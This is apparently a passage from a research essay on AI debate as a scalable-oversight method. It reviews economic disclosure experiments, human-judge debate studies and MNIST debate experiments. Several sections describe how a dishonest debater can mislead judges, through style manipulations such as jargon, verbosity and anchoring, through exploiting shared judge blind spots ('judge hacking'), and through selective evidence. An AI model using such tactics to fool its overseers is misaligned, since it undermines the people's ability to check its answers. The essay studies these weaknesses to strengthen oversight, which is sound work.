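People can do better in some settings. In *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025) made buyers unsure how much evidence a seller had to choose from. The buyers adapted quite effectively and, if anything, became more sceptical. Judges of AI debates usually face the same uncertainty, since they rarely know how many arguments Bob considered before choosing one.

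### An opponent with the same evidence

All these receivers faced a single sender, as a judge does in consultancy. In a debate, Alice may be able to show what Bob left out. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between informed parties can make up for a decision maker who isn't strategically sophisticated. They concluded that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but that competition alone is not enough in general.

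Suppose the judge takes everything the parties say at face value and is about to reach a wrong verdict. If at least one party would prefer the right verdict and can produce the evidence that leads to it, that party will do so. No wrong verdict can then occur in equilibrium, even if the judge never considers why each party said what it did.

For a face-value judge, the argument needs several conditions:

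1. For every wrong verdict the judge might reach, at least one party prefers the right one.
2. That party has the evidence that would correct the mistake.
3. The evidence is verifiable, so the other party can't produce an equally convincing fake.
4. The party can show all of the evidence that matters, at little cost and before time runs out.
5. The judge understands the evidence after seeing it.

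A zero-sum debate between two answers always meets the first condition. If Alaska is the right answer and the judge is leaning towards Bali, the mistake hurts Alice, who is arguing for Alaska. The condition can fail if both debaters benefit from the same error. For example, two debaters recommending different hotels on the same beach might both prefer that the judge not learn there are sharks in the water.

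The other conditions depend on the question and the debaters. Kovařík and Carey's aircraft example fails the fourth condition because Alice has only five turns to show that the aircraft passed ten checks.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the parties' preferences. In that case, unravelling can bring out the evidence even from a single party.

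### Competitors with different evidence

Experiments on competition often use sellers who each know about their own product. In *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019), two senders each saw a separate secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it. The receiver guessed both numbers and then named a preferred sender. Only one sender was paid, and the preferred sender had a 75% chance of being that one. A sender who hid a number therefore risked making the receiver prefer the other sender.

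| | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who revealed a 2 | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| Senders who revealed a 3 | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| Senders who revealed a 4 | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |

Competition between senders led them to disclose more evidence, so receivers earned more. But receivers did not get better at inferring what a sender's silence meant. The hidden numbers were lower under competition and receivers' guesses barely changed, so they overestimated a hidden number by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.44 without competition. Seeing one sender reveal a number also did not make them more suspicious of the other sender's silence.

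Receivers were nevertheless good at choosing between senders. When one sender revealed a number and the other hid theirs, receivers almost always preferred the one who revealed it. Even when the revealed number was only 2, they chose the sender who revealed it in 38 of the 39 cases where that sender was listed first. A judge might likewise favour the more open debater but still overestimate how good the other's hidden information is.

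In *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) found that sellers disclosed more under competition, but buyers became more naive, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra evidence. The researchers attributed this to their wording, because merely calling the situation competitive rather than monopolistic made buyers less sceptical, apparently because they felt safer.

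*Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams* (Zhang, 2018) describes an earlier version of the work. Sellers could choose which evidence about a product's value to show, and buyers bid for the product. The buyers bid less than the average of the evidence they saw, so they knew that sellers had selected it. But they still bid too much, and did particularly badly when sellers were competing.

A judge who knows that Alice and Bob are opponents may become less wary in the same way. This is partly justified if Alice can expose what Bob hides, but sellers in these experiments could reveal only their own evidence. Sheth's second sender couldn't reveal the first one's number, and so couldn't correct the receiver's mistake about it. The experiments therefore test whether rivalry makes people reveal more of their own evidence, but not Milgrom and Roberts's argument, which depends on one party revealing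 what the other would rather hide.

*Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016) models competing firms, some of whose customers are not suspicious enough when a firm doesn't disclose its quality. In the model, neither competition nor the presence of sophisticated customers necessarily protects these naive customers. Campaigns to educate consumers may even encourage firms to exploit those who remain naive. Similarly, having a few judges on a panel who understand the debaters' incentives may not keep the debaters honest towards the others.

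### Statements that nobody can check

Judges can't verify much of what debaters say. If Bob claims that a hotel's staff are friendly and the judge can't check, economists call the claim cheap talk, because Bob can lie as easily as tell the truth. Unravelling doesn't apply, since Bob can also say that a bad hotel is good.

A second speaker can still help if each speaker shares some interest with the listener. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested this idea in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. The truth had two parts: left or right, and up or down. Two senders knew both parts and sent messages to a receiver, who then chose one of the four combinations.

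Suppose the truth is left and down, which is therefore the receiver's best choice. The players rank the combinations as follows:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | Right, up | Left, down | Left, up | Right, down |
| Sender 2 | Right, down | Left, down | Right, up | Left, up |
| Receiver | Left, down | Left, up | Right, down | Right, up |

Neither sender's favorite outcome is the correct choice. But suppose the receiver listens to Sender 1 only about left and right, and to Sender 2 only about up and down. If Sender 1 truthfully says "left", Sender 2 is choosing between left-down and left-up, and prefers left-down. If Sender 2 truthfully says "down", Sender 1 is choosing between left-down and right-down, and also prefers left-down, so each sender has a reason to be honest if the other is.

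Receivers in the experiment generally identified the truth more often with two senders than with one. They did best when the rules allowed each sender to speak only about their assigned part. The two messages then could not contradict each other, and receivers almost always followed them. When senders could make recommendations about both parts, their honesty depended more on how their interests aligned with the receiver's.

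Lai and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Vespa and Wilson, which represented the possible truths as positions on circles. Full honesty was possible there too, but senders usually revealed only part of what they knew. Senders also exaggerated, and receivers used various rules of thumb to interpret their messages. Vespa and Wilson suggested level-k reasoning as one explanation. In another two-sender experiment, by Minozzi and Woon, the receiver didn't know how each sender was biased. Judges in a debate don't have this problem when they know which answer each debater has to defend.

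A zero-sum debate lacks the shared interests that made Lai and colleagues' senders honest. Alice wants the judge to choose Alaska whether or not it is the better destination. If an uncheckable claim made the judge more likely to choose Alaska, she would make it either way, so a judge who understood this would learn nothing from it. Bob can contradict her, but he would also do so either way. Competition helps here only if the debaters can turn their disagreement into something the judge can check.

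Costly misreporting falls between verifiable evidence and cheap talk. A sender can lie, but Bob, for example, might have to spend effort constructing a false argument or risk a penalty for being caught. In theory, two opposed senders can then lead a decision maker to the truth, but only if the decision maker believes, rather oddly, that whoever sends an unexpected message is deliberately acting against their own interests. Under more plausible beliefs, some of the truth stays hidden in equilibrium.

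Experimenters have compared one sender with two in such a game. The two senders were equally informed, had conflicting interests and could misreport at a cost. Adding the second sender did not improve the receiver's decisions, and it left the senders worse off. So an opponent who knows the truth and wants the judge to know it also needs a way to make the truth more convincing than the lie.

### When there is time for only two arguments

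Even if all the facts are verifiable, the debaters may not have time to present them all. In 2001, the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein asked how a listener should judge a debate under such a limit. In their example, you are arguing that education has improved in most of the world's capital cities. Your opponent proves that it has got worse in Bangkok. You can prove that it has improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, but you have time to mention only one and must decide which.

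Manila seems the strongest reply to the evidence about Bangkok, although it is only one city, like the others. It is the closest of the four to Bangkok, so a listener would expect you to mention it if you could. If you answered with Brussels instead, the listener might suspect that education had got worse in Manila too. The strength of a reply therefore depends on the argument it answers, because listeners also draw conclusions from the replies you didn't use.

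To work out the advantage for these five cities, suppose education is equally likely to have improved or got worse in each, independently, which gives 32 possible combinations. Alice goes first and argues that it improved in most of the cities, and Bob then argues that it got worse in most. Both know all the facts, but each may prove only one.

A listener who just counts the evidence will hear one city for each side in 30 of the 32 combinations. The listener then has to toss a coin and gets 15 verdicts wrong on average.

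Now suppose the listener announces in advance which replies will defeat each opening:

| Alice's opening | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| Bangkok improved | Manila got worse |
| Cairo improved | Brussels got worse |
| Manila improved | Cairo or Mexico City got worse |
| Brussels improved | Bangkok or Mexico City got worse |
| Mexico City improved | Bangkok or Cairo got worse |

If Alice opens with Bangkok and Bob replies with Cairo, Alice wins. Bob would have used Manila if he could, so the listener can infer that education improved in Manila too, even though neither debater mentioned it.

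If both debaters play their best, this rule gives the wrong verdict in only three of the 32 combinations. Alice wins when she should lose if education improved only in Bangkok and Manila, or only in Cairo and Brussels. She loses when she should win if it improved only in Manila, Brussels and Mexico City. No other list of winning replies does better. If Alice could prove what happened in two cities herself and Bob never spoke, the best rule would make four mistakes, so adding an opponent reduces the errors only slightly in this small example.

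The same two facts can lead to different verdicts depending on who speaks first. Under this rule, Alice wins if she opens with Bangkok and Bob replies with Cairo, but Bob wins if he opens with Cairo and Alice replies with Bangkok. This looks unfair to someone weighing only the facts, but it makes sense once a reply also counts as evidence about the replies the debater did not give.

A listener can apply the table without knowing any of this, so the inference depth is zero, as it was for the novice scoring a game of Go. But the debaters need to understand the rule and search their options correctly. If Bob forgot about Manila, his reply would mislead the listener.

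### How much scepticism an opponent can replace

The value of an opponent depends on how often the opponent can expose what the other side hides. Return to the hotel with a rating from 1 to 5, and suppose Bob expects a face-value judge, so he shows a 4 or a 5 and hides the rest. Alice has a copy of the rating with some probability *q* and shows it whenever it is below 3. If neither debater shows anything, the rating is either a 3, which neither gains by showing, or a 1 or 2 that Alice doesn't have. The best estimate is then

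(3 + (1 − q)(1 + 2)) / (1 + 2(1 − q))

| Chance that Alice has the rating | Best estimate after both stay silent | Face-value judge's overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 |

The judge needs to be incentive-aware if Alice never has the rating. If she always has it, the face-value judge is right, and a judge who still assumed the worst would be unfair to the hotel. Between these extremes, the judge should be more suspicious the less often Alice has the rating. The judge can't learn how often she has it from her silence, but developers could estimate this by testing how often she exposes hidden evidence.

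A judge can thus manage without strategic sophistication when an opponent knows what is missing, can prove it in the time available, and gains by doing so. Sheth's competing senders didn't know each other's numbers, and the senders in the costly-misreporting game couldn't prove what they knew, so receivers in both cases still had to decide for themselves how far to trust what they were told.

The most direct test of Milgrom and Roberts's argument would give two opposed parties the same verifiable evidence and have an untrained person judge between them. None of these experiments did this. Experiments with AI debaters come closer, because both debaters can often quote from the same text.

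## What human judges do in AI debates

In the usual AI debate experiment, both debaters have read a text that the judge cannot see. If Bob quotes a misleading passage, Alice can quote the next line. Milgrom and Roberts's argument implies that a judge in this position may be able to take the evidence at face value and still reach the right verdict. These judges' scores, mistakes and written explanations give some clues about how they reason.

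### Debates about a hidden story

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell, proposed that researchers begin with experiments that involve no AI. Barnes and Christiano describe an early series of debates between people in their *Writeup*. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

The first published results came in 2022, when Parrish and colleagues tested debates on hard questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. One study used a single turn of argument and the other used two, and the debates did not help judges in either. Carro and colleagues describe these as short debates without full access to the information. The format also gave judges little chance to infer anything from an unanswered claim, because a single turn leaves no room for a reply.

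In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with debaters who could read a story that the judge couldn't. They tried both people and AI systems as debaters.

| Who argued | Judges' accuracy after debate | Judges' accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| AI systems | 78% | 80% |

The difference was statistically significant for people (p = 0.04) but not for AI systems. Debates were also only 68% as long as consultancies, according to *Debate helps supervise human experts*, a forum post about the same study.

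The post also explains why judges reached wrong verdicts. In consultancies between people, 52% of errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can prevent this by quoting the evidence. In debates between people, 46% of errors came from mistakes by the honest debater.

Some of those mistakes may have misled judges who reasoned well. Suppose Bob makes a false claim about the story and Alice, who has the honest side, overlooks it. A judge who reasons that Alice would have objected to a false claim will believe Bob. The published breakdown doesn't separate this kind of mistake from others, such as choosing a weak quotation, so it doesn't show how often judges drew a conclusion from an unanswered point or missed one.

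Judges rated the AI debaters even lower than people for how well they engaged with their opponents' arguments, at 1.6 compared with 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 35% of the material the AI debaters quoted repeated something they had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. If Bob rarely answers anything Alice says, the judge learns almost nothing from his failure to answer one particular claim. These systems date from 2023, and current ones argue far better.

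Judges also varied widely in accuracy. The two best judged 36 debates between people and got every one right, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. Two judges with the average accuracy of 84% would have about a 0.2% chance of a perfect record (0.84³⁶), although picking out the best two afterwards makes such a record less surprising. The best two may have thought harder about the debaters' incentives, or they may have read the quotations more carefully.

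*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used QuALITY stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters were AI systems that wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the best. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, more often than after consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

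In one version, the judge could ask questions after each round. This can reduce the inference depth. The judge still has to notice that Bob has ignored a damaging quotation, but can then ask him about it instead of working out what his silence means.

### Judges who begin with the wrong belief

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people already have opinions. Some judges held mainstream beliefs and others were sceptical of them. Debate improved accuracy by 4% to 10% more than consultancy did. Mainstream judges gained up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptical judges who had started out wrong gained 4.7%.

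The sceptics may have reasoned as deeply as the other judges despite their smaller gain. Suppose two judges read the same transcript, allow for the debaters' incentives in the same way, and both conclude that it triples the odds in favour of a claim. A judge who began at 80% (odds of 4) ends at 92% (odds of 12), while one who began at 20% (odds of 0.25) ends at 43% (odds of 0.75) and still rejects the claim.

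Carro and colleagues picked subjects on which people's beliefs were weaker, including quantum computers, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. They recruited people online, kept 507 responses across five experiments, and told participants not to look anything up. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The participant then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three turns of at most 100 words.

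One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The first debater argued that the United States had banned them and so restricted an existing market. The second argued that the government had paid for research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. In the opening round, the first debater mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The second said that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

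Both debaters wrote at the same time, so the second debater's failure to mention Concorde in the first round is not evidence either way. In the second round, a judge who had never heard of Concorde could treat silence as evidence that it existed, reasoning that an opponent who was able to deny its existence would have done so. But the second debater could also deny it falsely, because there were no verified quotations and the judge had no way to check.

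| | Consultancy | Debate, same question afterwards | Debate, related question afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 80 | 92 | 89 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% | 50.6% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Went from right to wrong | 22.5% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Went from wrong to right | 20.0% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Average confidence before | 57.4% | 58.2% | 53.1% |
| Average confidence after | 73.4% | 67.9% | 57.1% |

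The improvement after debate on the same question was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The last column shows accuracy on a different point within the same subject, which Carro and colleagues asked about to see whether the correction would carry over. Accuracy was higher there too, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the main debate experiment, 23 of the 92 judges changed their answers, and 19 of them moved to the right one. If they had changed their answers at random, only 13 or 14 would have moved to the right one. A larger share of judges changed their answers in consultancy (34 of 80), but 16 moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it.

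The size of the advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate judges started 10 points lower, so they had more room to improve, and the gap between the final scores (53 of 92 correct versus 39 of 80) is small enough to be due to chance.

Judges' confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy while their accuracy fell slightly, which is the closest these results come to a sign of face-value judging. The experimenters told the consultant which answer to defend, so judges would hear a fluent case whether or not the answer was true. An incentive-aware judge should become only slightly more confident after hearing one. The rise isn't proof, because judges also questioned the consultant and may have been reassured by good answers.

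Judges could also have improved after debate without considering the debaters' incentives. Carro and colleagues reported in earlier work that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. If the copy defending the false statement wrote a weaker case, a judge who took both cases at face value could have picked the stronger one and been right more often than before the debate.

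### Votes, discussion and shared mistakes

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. In one experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate, answered separately, and then discussed the debate online for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. During the discussion, about as many people switched away from the right answer as switched to it, but confidence rose.

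In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI systems, one assigned to each statement, without being told what the systems were. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion. Neither increase was statistically significant.

The voting analysis used no new data. It combined people who had read the same debate in different experiments into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest final accuracy of any human protocol tried.

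Most of that 19-point gain comes from the debate, because the first figure in each pair is also a vote. Comparing the final votes with single judges shows what voting adds. In a largely overlapping pool, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so the majority vote added about one point and weighting about four. By the formula used for larger panels, three judges of that accuracy who erred independently would reach the right majority 66.7% of the time. The real groups fell a little short of this, which may be chance with only 72 groups, but is also what one would expect if a misleading debate tends to mislead several of its readers at once.

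In a theoretical paper on judge hacking, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) are particularly worried about mistakes that judges share. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and diverse juries might reduce the risk. Adding jurors helps only if they have different blind spots, because then a claim that fools one of them will usually not fool most of them.

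Suppose each of three jurors is wrong about 10% of claims. The majority is also wrong about 10% if the jurors are all wrong about the same claims, but only 2.8% if their errors are independent. A diverse jury therefore makes it harder for a debater to find a claim that the majority gets wrong, but a debater who is free to search may still find one.

The voting results fit the first half of the argument. After the debate, the majority vote was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members began with the true general belief, but only 41.7% of the time in groups where most began with the false one, so the latter usually kept their members' mistake. As in the calculation with eleven judges, majority voting protects much better against scattered guesses than against a shared error.

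The claim about diversity remains untested with people, because Carro and colleagues compared diverse and uniform panels only among AI judges. They also fixed both statements in advance, so the debaters couldn't look for a claim that would fool a particular group. They note that their results describe the average case, whereas Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial.

The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a different defence, which changes the rules of the debate instead of the judges. Bob may choose a class of questions and rewrite the judge's answers to them, as long as the class covers at most a small fraction, ε, of all the questions the judge might face. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win in equilibrium only if her argument would survive errors on any such fraction, so an honest Alice must avoid resting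 her whole case on one answer. According to the post, it is less clear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

### Detective debates with a manipulated side

Carro and colleagues asked their debaters to argue well, whereas Liu and colleagues asked some of theirs to argue badly in ways that people might like. Liu's team used four detective stories with known solutions. For each story, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the whole story and could not invent facts. The judge, who hadn't read the story, saw two opening accounts, two arguments and two rebuttals, then chose a suspect.

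In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- Anchoring keeps returning to the facts from that side's opening account, so that they frame everything else.
- Verbosity adds words and supporting detail without changing the overall argument.
- Fallacy uses a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon uses technical or legal language that adds no information.

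The experiment manipulated the side accusing the culprit as often as the other side, to separate the technique's effect from that of the truth. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The first speaker was chosen by 66.9% of judges when that speaker's side was manipulated, and by 49.7% when the second speaker's side was. The average shift towards the manipulated side was half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

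In the debates that nobody had manipulated, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker's side, compared with 66.9% when that side was manipulated. The techniques therefore seem to have helped only the second speaker. But only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates, so the 70.8% figure could be off by 10 points in either direction.

The evidence for each technique on its own is weak:

| Technique | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% confidence interval | p, before correction |
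|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| Fallacy | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |

All four estimates have the same sign, but every interval includes zero. Liu and colleagues also found no evidence that the techniques differed in strength. A debate designer can conclude that style matters, but not that banning long speeches would help more than banning jargon.

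Two features of the design affect how well the 8.6-point effect would generalize to other debates. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so they selected for manipulations that worked. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged from the unmanipulated debate, so Alice could not point out that Bob had begun using legal jargon. An opponent who could respond might have reduced the effect, or judges might have ignored the warning.

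Few judges spotted the manipulation. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55% reported bias, but so did 49% of those who read an unmanipulated one. Only 30% correctly named the biased side, and 11% the technique. Judges who named the correct side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but judges were asked about bias after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

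Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit (52% correct) than the other judges (51%). The manipulated side was telling the truth in half of the debates, so a judge who turned against it for its style would often have rejected the right answer. Suspicion of a debater helps only if the suspicious behaviour is more common among debaters who are wrong.

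Experience didn't help either. Judges who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't, and familiarity with the technique used in a debate made no difference to whether they followed it. The 107 most confident judges were right less than half the time. This conflicts with Carro and colleagues' results, in which judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. Weighting votes by confidence worked in their experiment, but it could make a panel less accurate on questions like these.

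Liu and colleagues also report a strong effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. However, each story was run in only one order, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in the two stories that people found easiest, so the effect may come from the stories rather than the order. Running each story in both orders would separate the two effects.

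### What judges wrote about their verdicts

After deciding, judges could explain their reasoning. Two researchers read 242 of these explanations and recorded the main basis for each verdict:

| Main basis for the verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Who had the opportunity | 92 |
| Physical evidence | 56 |
| Suspicious behaviour | 38 |
| The two sides' arguments, as arguments | 17 |
| A hunch, or no reason given | 17 |
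| Motive, character or sympathy | 11 |
| A contradiction in somebody's story | 9 |
| The judge's own circumstances | 2 |

Only 17 people (7%) wrote mainly about the arguments themselves. The others wrote about the crime, much as they might have if they had read the story themselves instead of facts selected for them. No category covers judges who drew a conclusion from what one side left out or failed to answer.

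The explanations don't show that about nine in ten were face-value judges. The researchers had asked the judges to say who committed the crime, so they naturally answered in terms of the crime. A judge might have discounted a claim because Bob had a reason to make it, and then mentioned only the remaining evidence.

In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. Colonel Barrow wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Fiona Duncan, the thief, wears pointed heels of the kind that leave dents in the thick carpet. The debater accusing the colonel talked about his pockets, and some judges found this convincing. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with two of the 13 who relied on opportunity.

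A judge could have reached the right answer by comparing the two clues, without thinking about either debater. Large pockets show only that the colonel could have carried a necklace, while the dents suggest who went to the bed. A judge could also have used incentive-aware reasoning, by asking why the debater who accused the colonel offered no stronger evidence than his pockets despite having read the whole story. That judge might still have written only "the marks in the carpet" as an explanation.

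Across all four stories, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. But most of them were judging the two easiest stories, and in one of those they did worse than the other judges (63% against 76%). Relying on physical evidence didn't protect them from manipulation either, because 69% of those who read a manipulated debate chose the manipulated side. The 19 judges who pointed out a flaw in somebody's reasoning chose the manipulated side less often, 47% of the time, but that group is too small to establish much.

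### Why accuracy does not reveal a judge's level

After debate, judges were right about 52% of the time in the detective stories and 88% of the time in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. The difficulty of the questions, the debaters' skill and what the judges could check also differed, so this gap is not evidence of a difference in levels of strategic reasoning.

Even within one experiment, very different groups of judges can produce the same score. Suppose a share *k* of judges work out the right verdict, a share *m* are misled, and the rest guess. Then

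accuracy = k + (1 − k − m)/2 = 1/2 + (k − m)/2

Accuracy therefore depends only on the difference between *k* and *m*. Carro and colleagues' 57.6% requires a difference of 15.2 percentage points, and any of these groups would supply it:

| Work out the verdict | Misled | Guess | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.2% | 0% | 84.8% | 57.6% |
| 50.0% | 34.8% | 15.2% | 57.6% |
| 57.6% | 42.4% | 0% | 57.6% |

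*k* is also not the share of incentive-aware judges. A judge who remembers Concorde can work out the verdict in the supersonic debate without thinking about either debater, and an incentive-aware judge can be misled if an honest debater overlooks a lie. Comparing debate with consultancy doesn't solve this problem, because adding an opponent gives the judge both more evidence and another debater whose silences may mean something.

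*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure even for comparing oversight protocols, and proposes comparing the agents' scores instead. This measure may be better for choosing a protocol, but it doesn't show how a judge reached a verdict.

### An experiment that could separate the judges

To identify a judge's level, researchers would have to keep the visible evidence fixed and change only what it implies. The simplest way is to vary whether the opponent could rebut. None of the experiments with human judges did this.

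Suppose every judge reads the same short debate about the hotel in Bali. Alice says that the hotel is dirty, and Bob replies that the beach is beautiful. The judge then estimates the hotel's inspection score from 0 to 100. Every score is equally likely at the start, and the judge knows that Alice hasn't seen the certificate and would call the hotel dirty in any case. The judges receive different information about Bob:

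1. The first group learns that Bob didn't have the certificate, so he couldn't have used it to answer Alice.
2. The second group learns that Bob had the certificate and could have shown it, and that he expected a face-value judge.
3. The third group learns that Bob had the certificate and could have shown it, and that he expected an incentive-aware judge.

If Bob plans as he did in the earlier certificate example, the three kinds of judge should give different estimates:

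| Judge | Bob couldn't rebut | Bob could, and expected a face-value judge | Bob could, and expected an incentive-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-value | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Incentive-aware | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Anticipating | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

The first two groups show whether judges consider Bob's incentives, and the last two show whether they also consider his planning. Asking for an estimate instead of a verdict helps distinguish the three kinds of judge, since all of them might reject the hotel.

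Real people playing Bob wouldn't follow these plans exactly. The researchers would need to have many people play him for money under each set of conditions and use the average score those players hid as the correct answer. They could then calculate how much of the necessary correction judges made, as in the disclosure experiments.

Some judges might lower their estimates just because someone mentioned a certificate. To control for this, a fourth group could learn that Bob had the certificate but earned the same whatever the verdict, and that he had shown it or left it out at random. If their estimates fell as far as the second group's, the judges would be reacting to the missing certificate rather than to Bob's reasons for hiding it.

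The experiment would need about 44 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, assuming judges' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points. Distinguishing incentive-aware from anticipating judges would take more people, because their estimates differ by at most 12.5 points. Each person should begin with only one version, because someone who sees two side by side may guess what the researchers are looking for.

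A similar test could use full debates between AI systems. After the last round, Bob either gets one extra turn to challenge one of Alice's claims or doesn't. Researchers can run the AI debater from that point both ways. If Bob declines the extra turn, both versions contain the same arguments, so the researchers can truthfully tell one group of judges that he had no extra turn and another that he declined one.

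Suppose half of all such claims by Alice are true, and Bob would challenge 80% of the false ones and none of the true ones. If Bob has no extra turn, a judge should give the claim a 50% chance of being true. If he has an extra turn and declines it, the chance rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. A judge who takes claims at face value would give the same estimate in both cases. The researchers should compare the judges' estimates rather than their accuracy, because both groups would be reading about the same claims.

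To use Bob's silence as evidence, a judge has to imagine what he would have done if Alice had been lying. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list limited counterfactual reasoning as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Many judges might therefore treat the two cases alike. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal for modelling human judges' errors, recommends asking judges which claims seemed suspicious. Here, researchers should ask only after the judge has given an estimate, because the question might prompt the reasoning they want to measure.

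## What happens when debaters reason further than the judge

When the judge is a program, researchers can control what information it has about how the debaters chose their evidence. They can also make the debaters stronger step by step while leaving the judge unchanged, and neither is easy to do with human judges.

### A judge that takes pixels at face value

Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image-recognition program, which served as the judge, to name a digit from six of its bright pixels, picked at random. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The debaters took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. They couldn't fake a pixel, but each revealed the ones that most helped its case.

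The judge went on treating the pixels as a random sample, so it was a face-value judge. The honest debater still won far more often than the judge had been right by itself:

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar free to change digit | Honest debater wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

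Much of the gain came from making the liar name a digit before any pixels were revealed. Suppose the image is a 4. If the liar has committed to 9, the honest debater only needs pixels that fit a 4 better than a 9, whereas without a commitment the same few pixels have to rule out every other digit. Irving and colleagues tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted it as a win for the liar if any of them worked, so the liar's losses didn't come from choosing a poor lie.

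When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were fairly scattered. In debate, the lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Debate removed most of the judge's scattered errors, but the liar still won by exploiting a systematic one.

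"AI Safety via Debate" compared debate only with showing the judge randomly chosen pixels. The experiment couldn't rule out that a single player choosing pixels skilfully would have helped the judge just as much.

### Judges that learn how players choose evidence

An August 2026 remake of the experiment added a consultant. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them, giving 58,905 possible combinations. They used digits, clothing and colour photographs, each in its original form and in an altered form without the simplest statistical cues.

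The consultant named what the image showed and picked all four cells. In the two-turn debate, Alice named an answer and picked two cells, and Bob then picked two that would lower the judge's confidence in her answer. Both played exact minimax, meaning a program worked through every possible continuation and chose the move with the best guaranteed result.

The experimenters could also weaken the players by making them choose randomly from, for example, their best ten or best thousand options. At the weakest setting, the cells were random, and the player named whichever answer the judge would favour on average across all combinations. The table gives the share of images for which the consultant or Alice named the right answer when the judge was trained only on random cells.

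| Images | Random cells | Consultant at full strength | Debate at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
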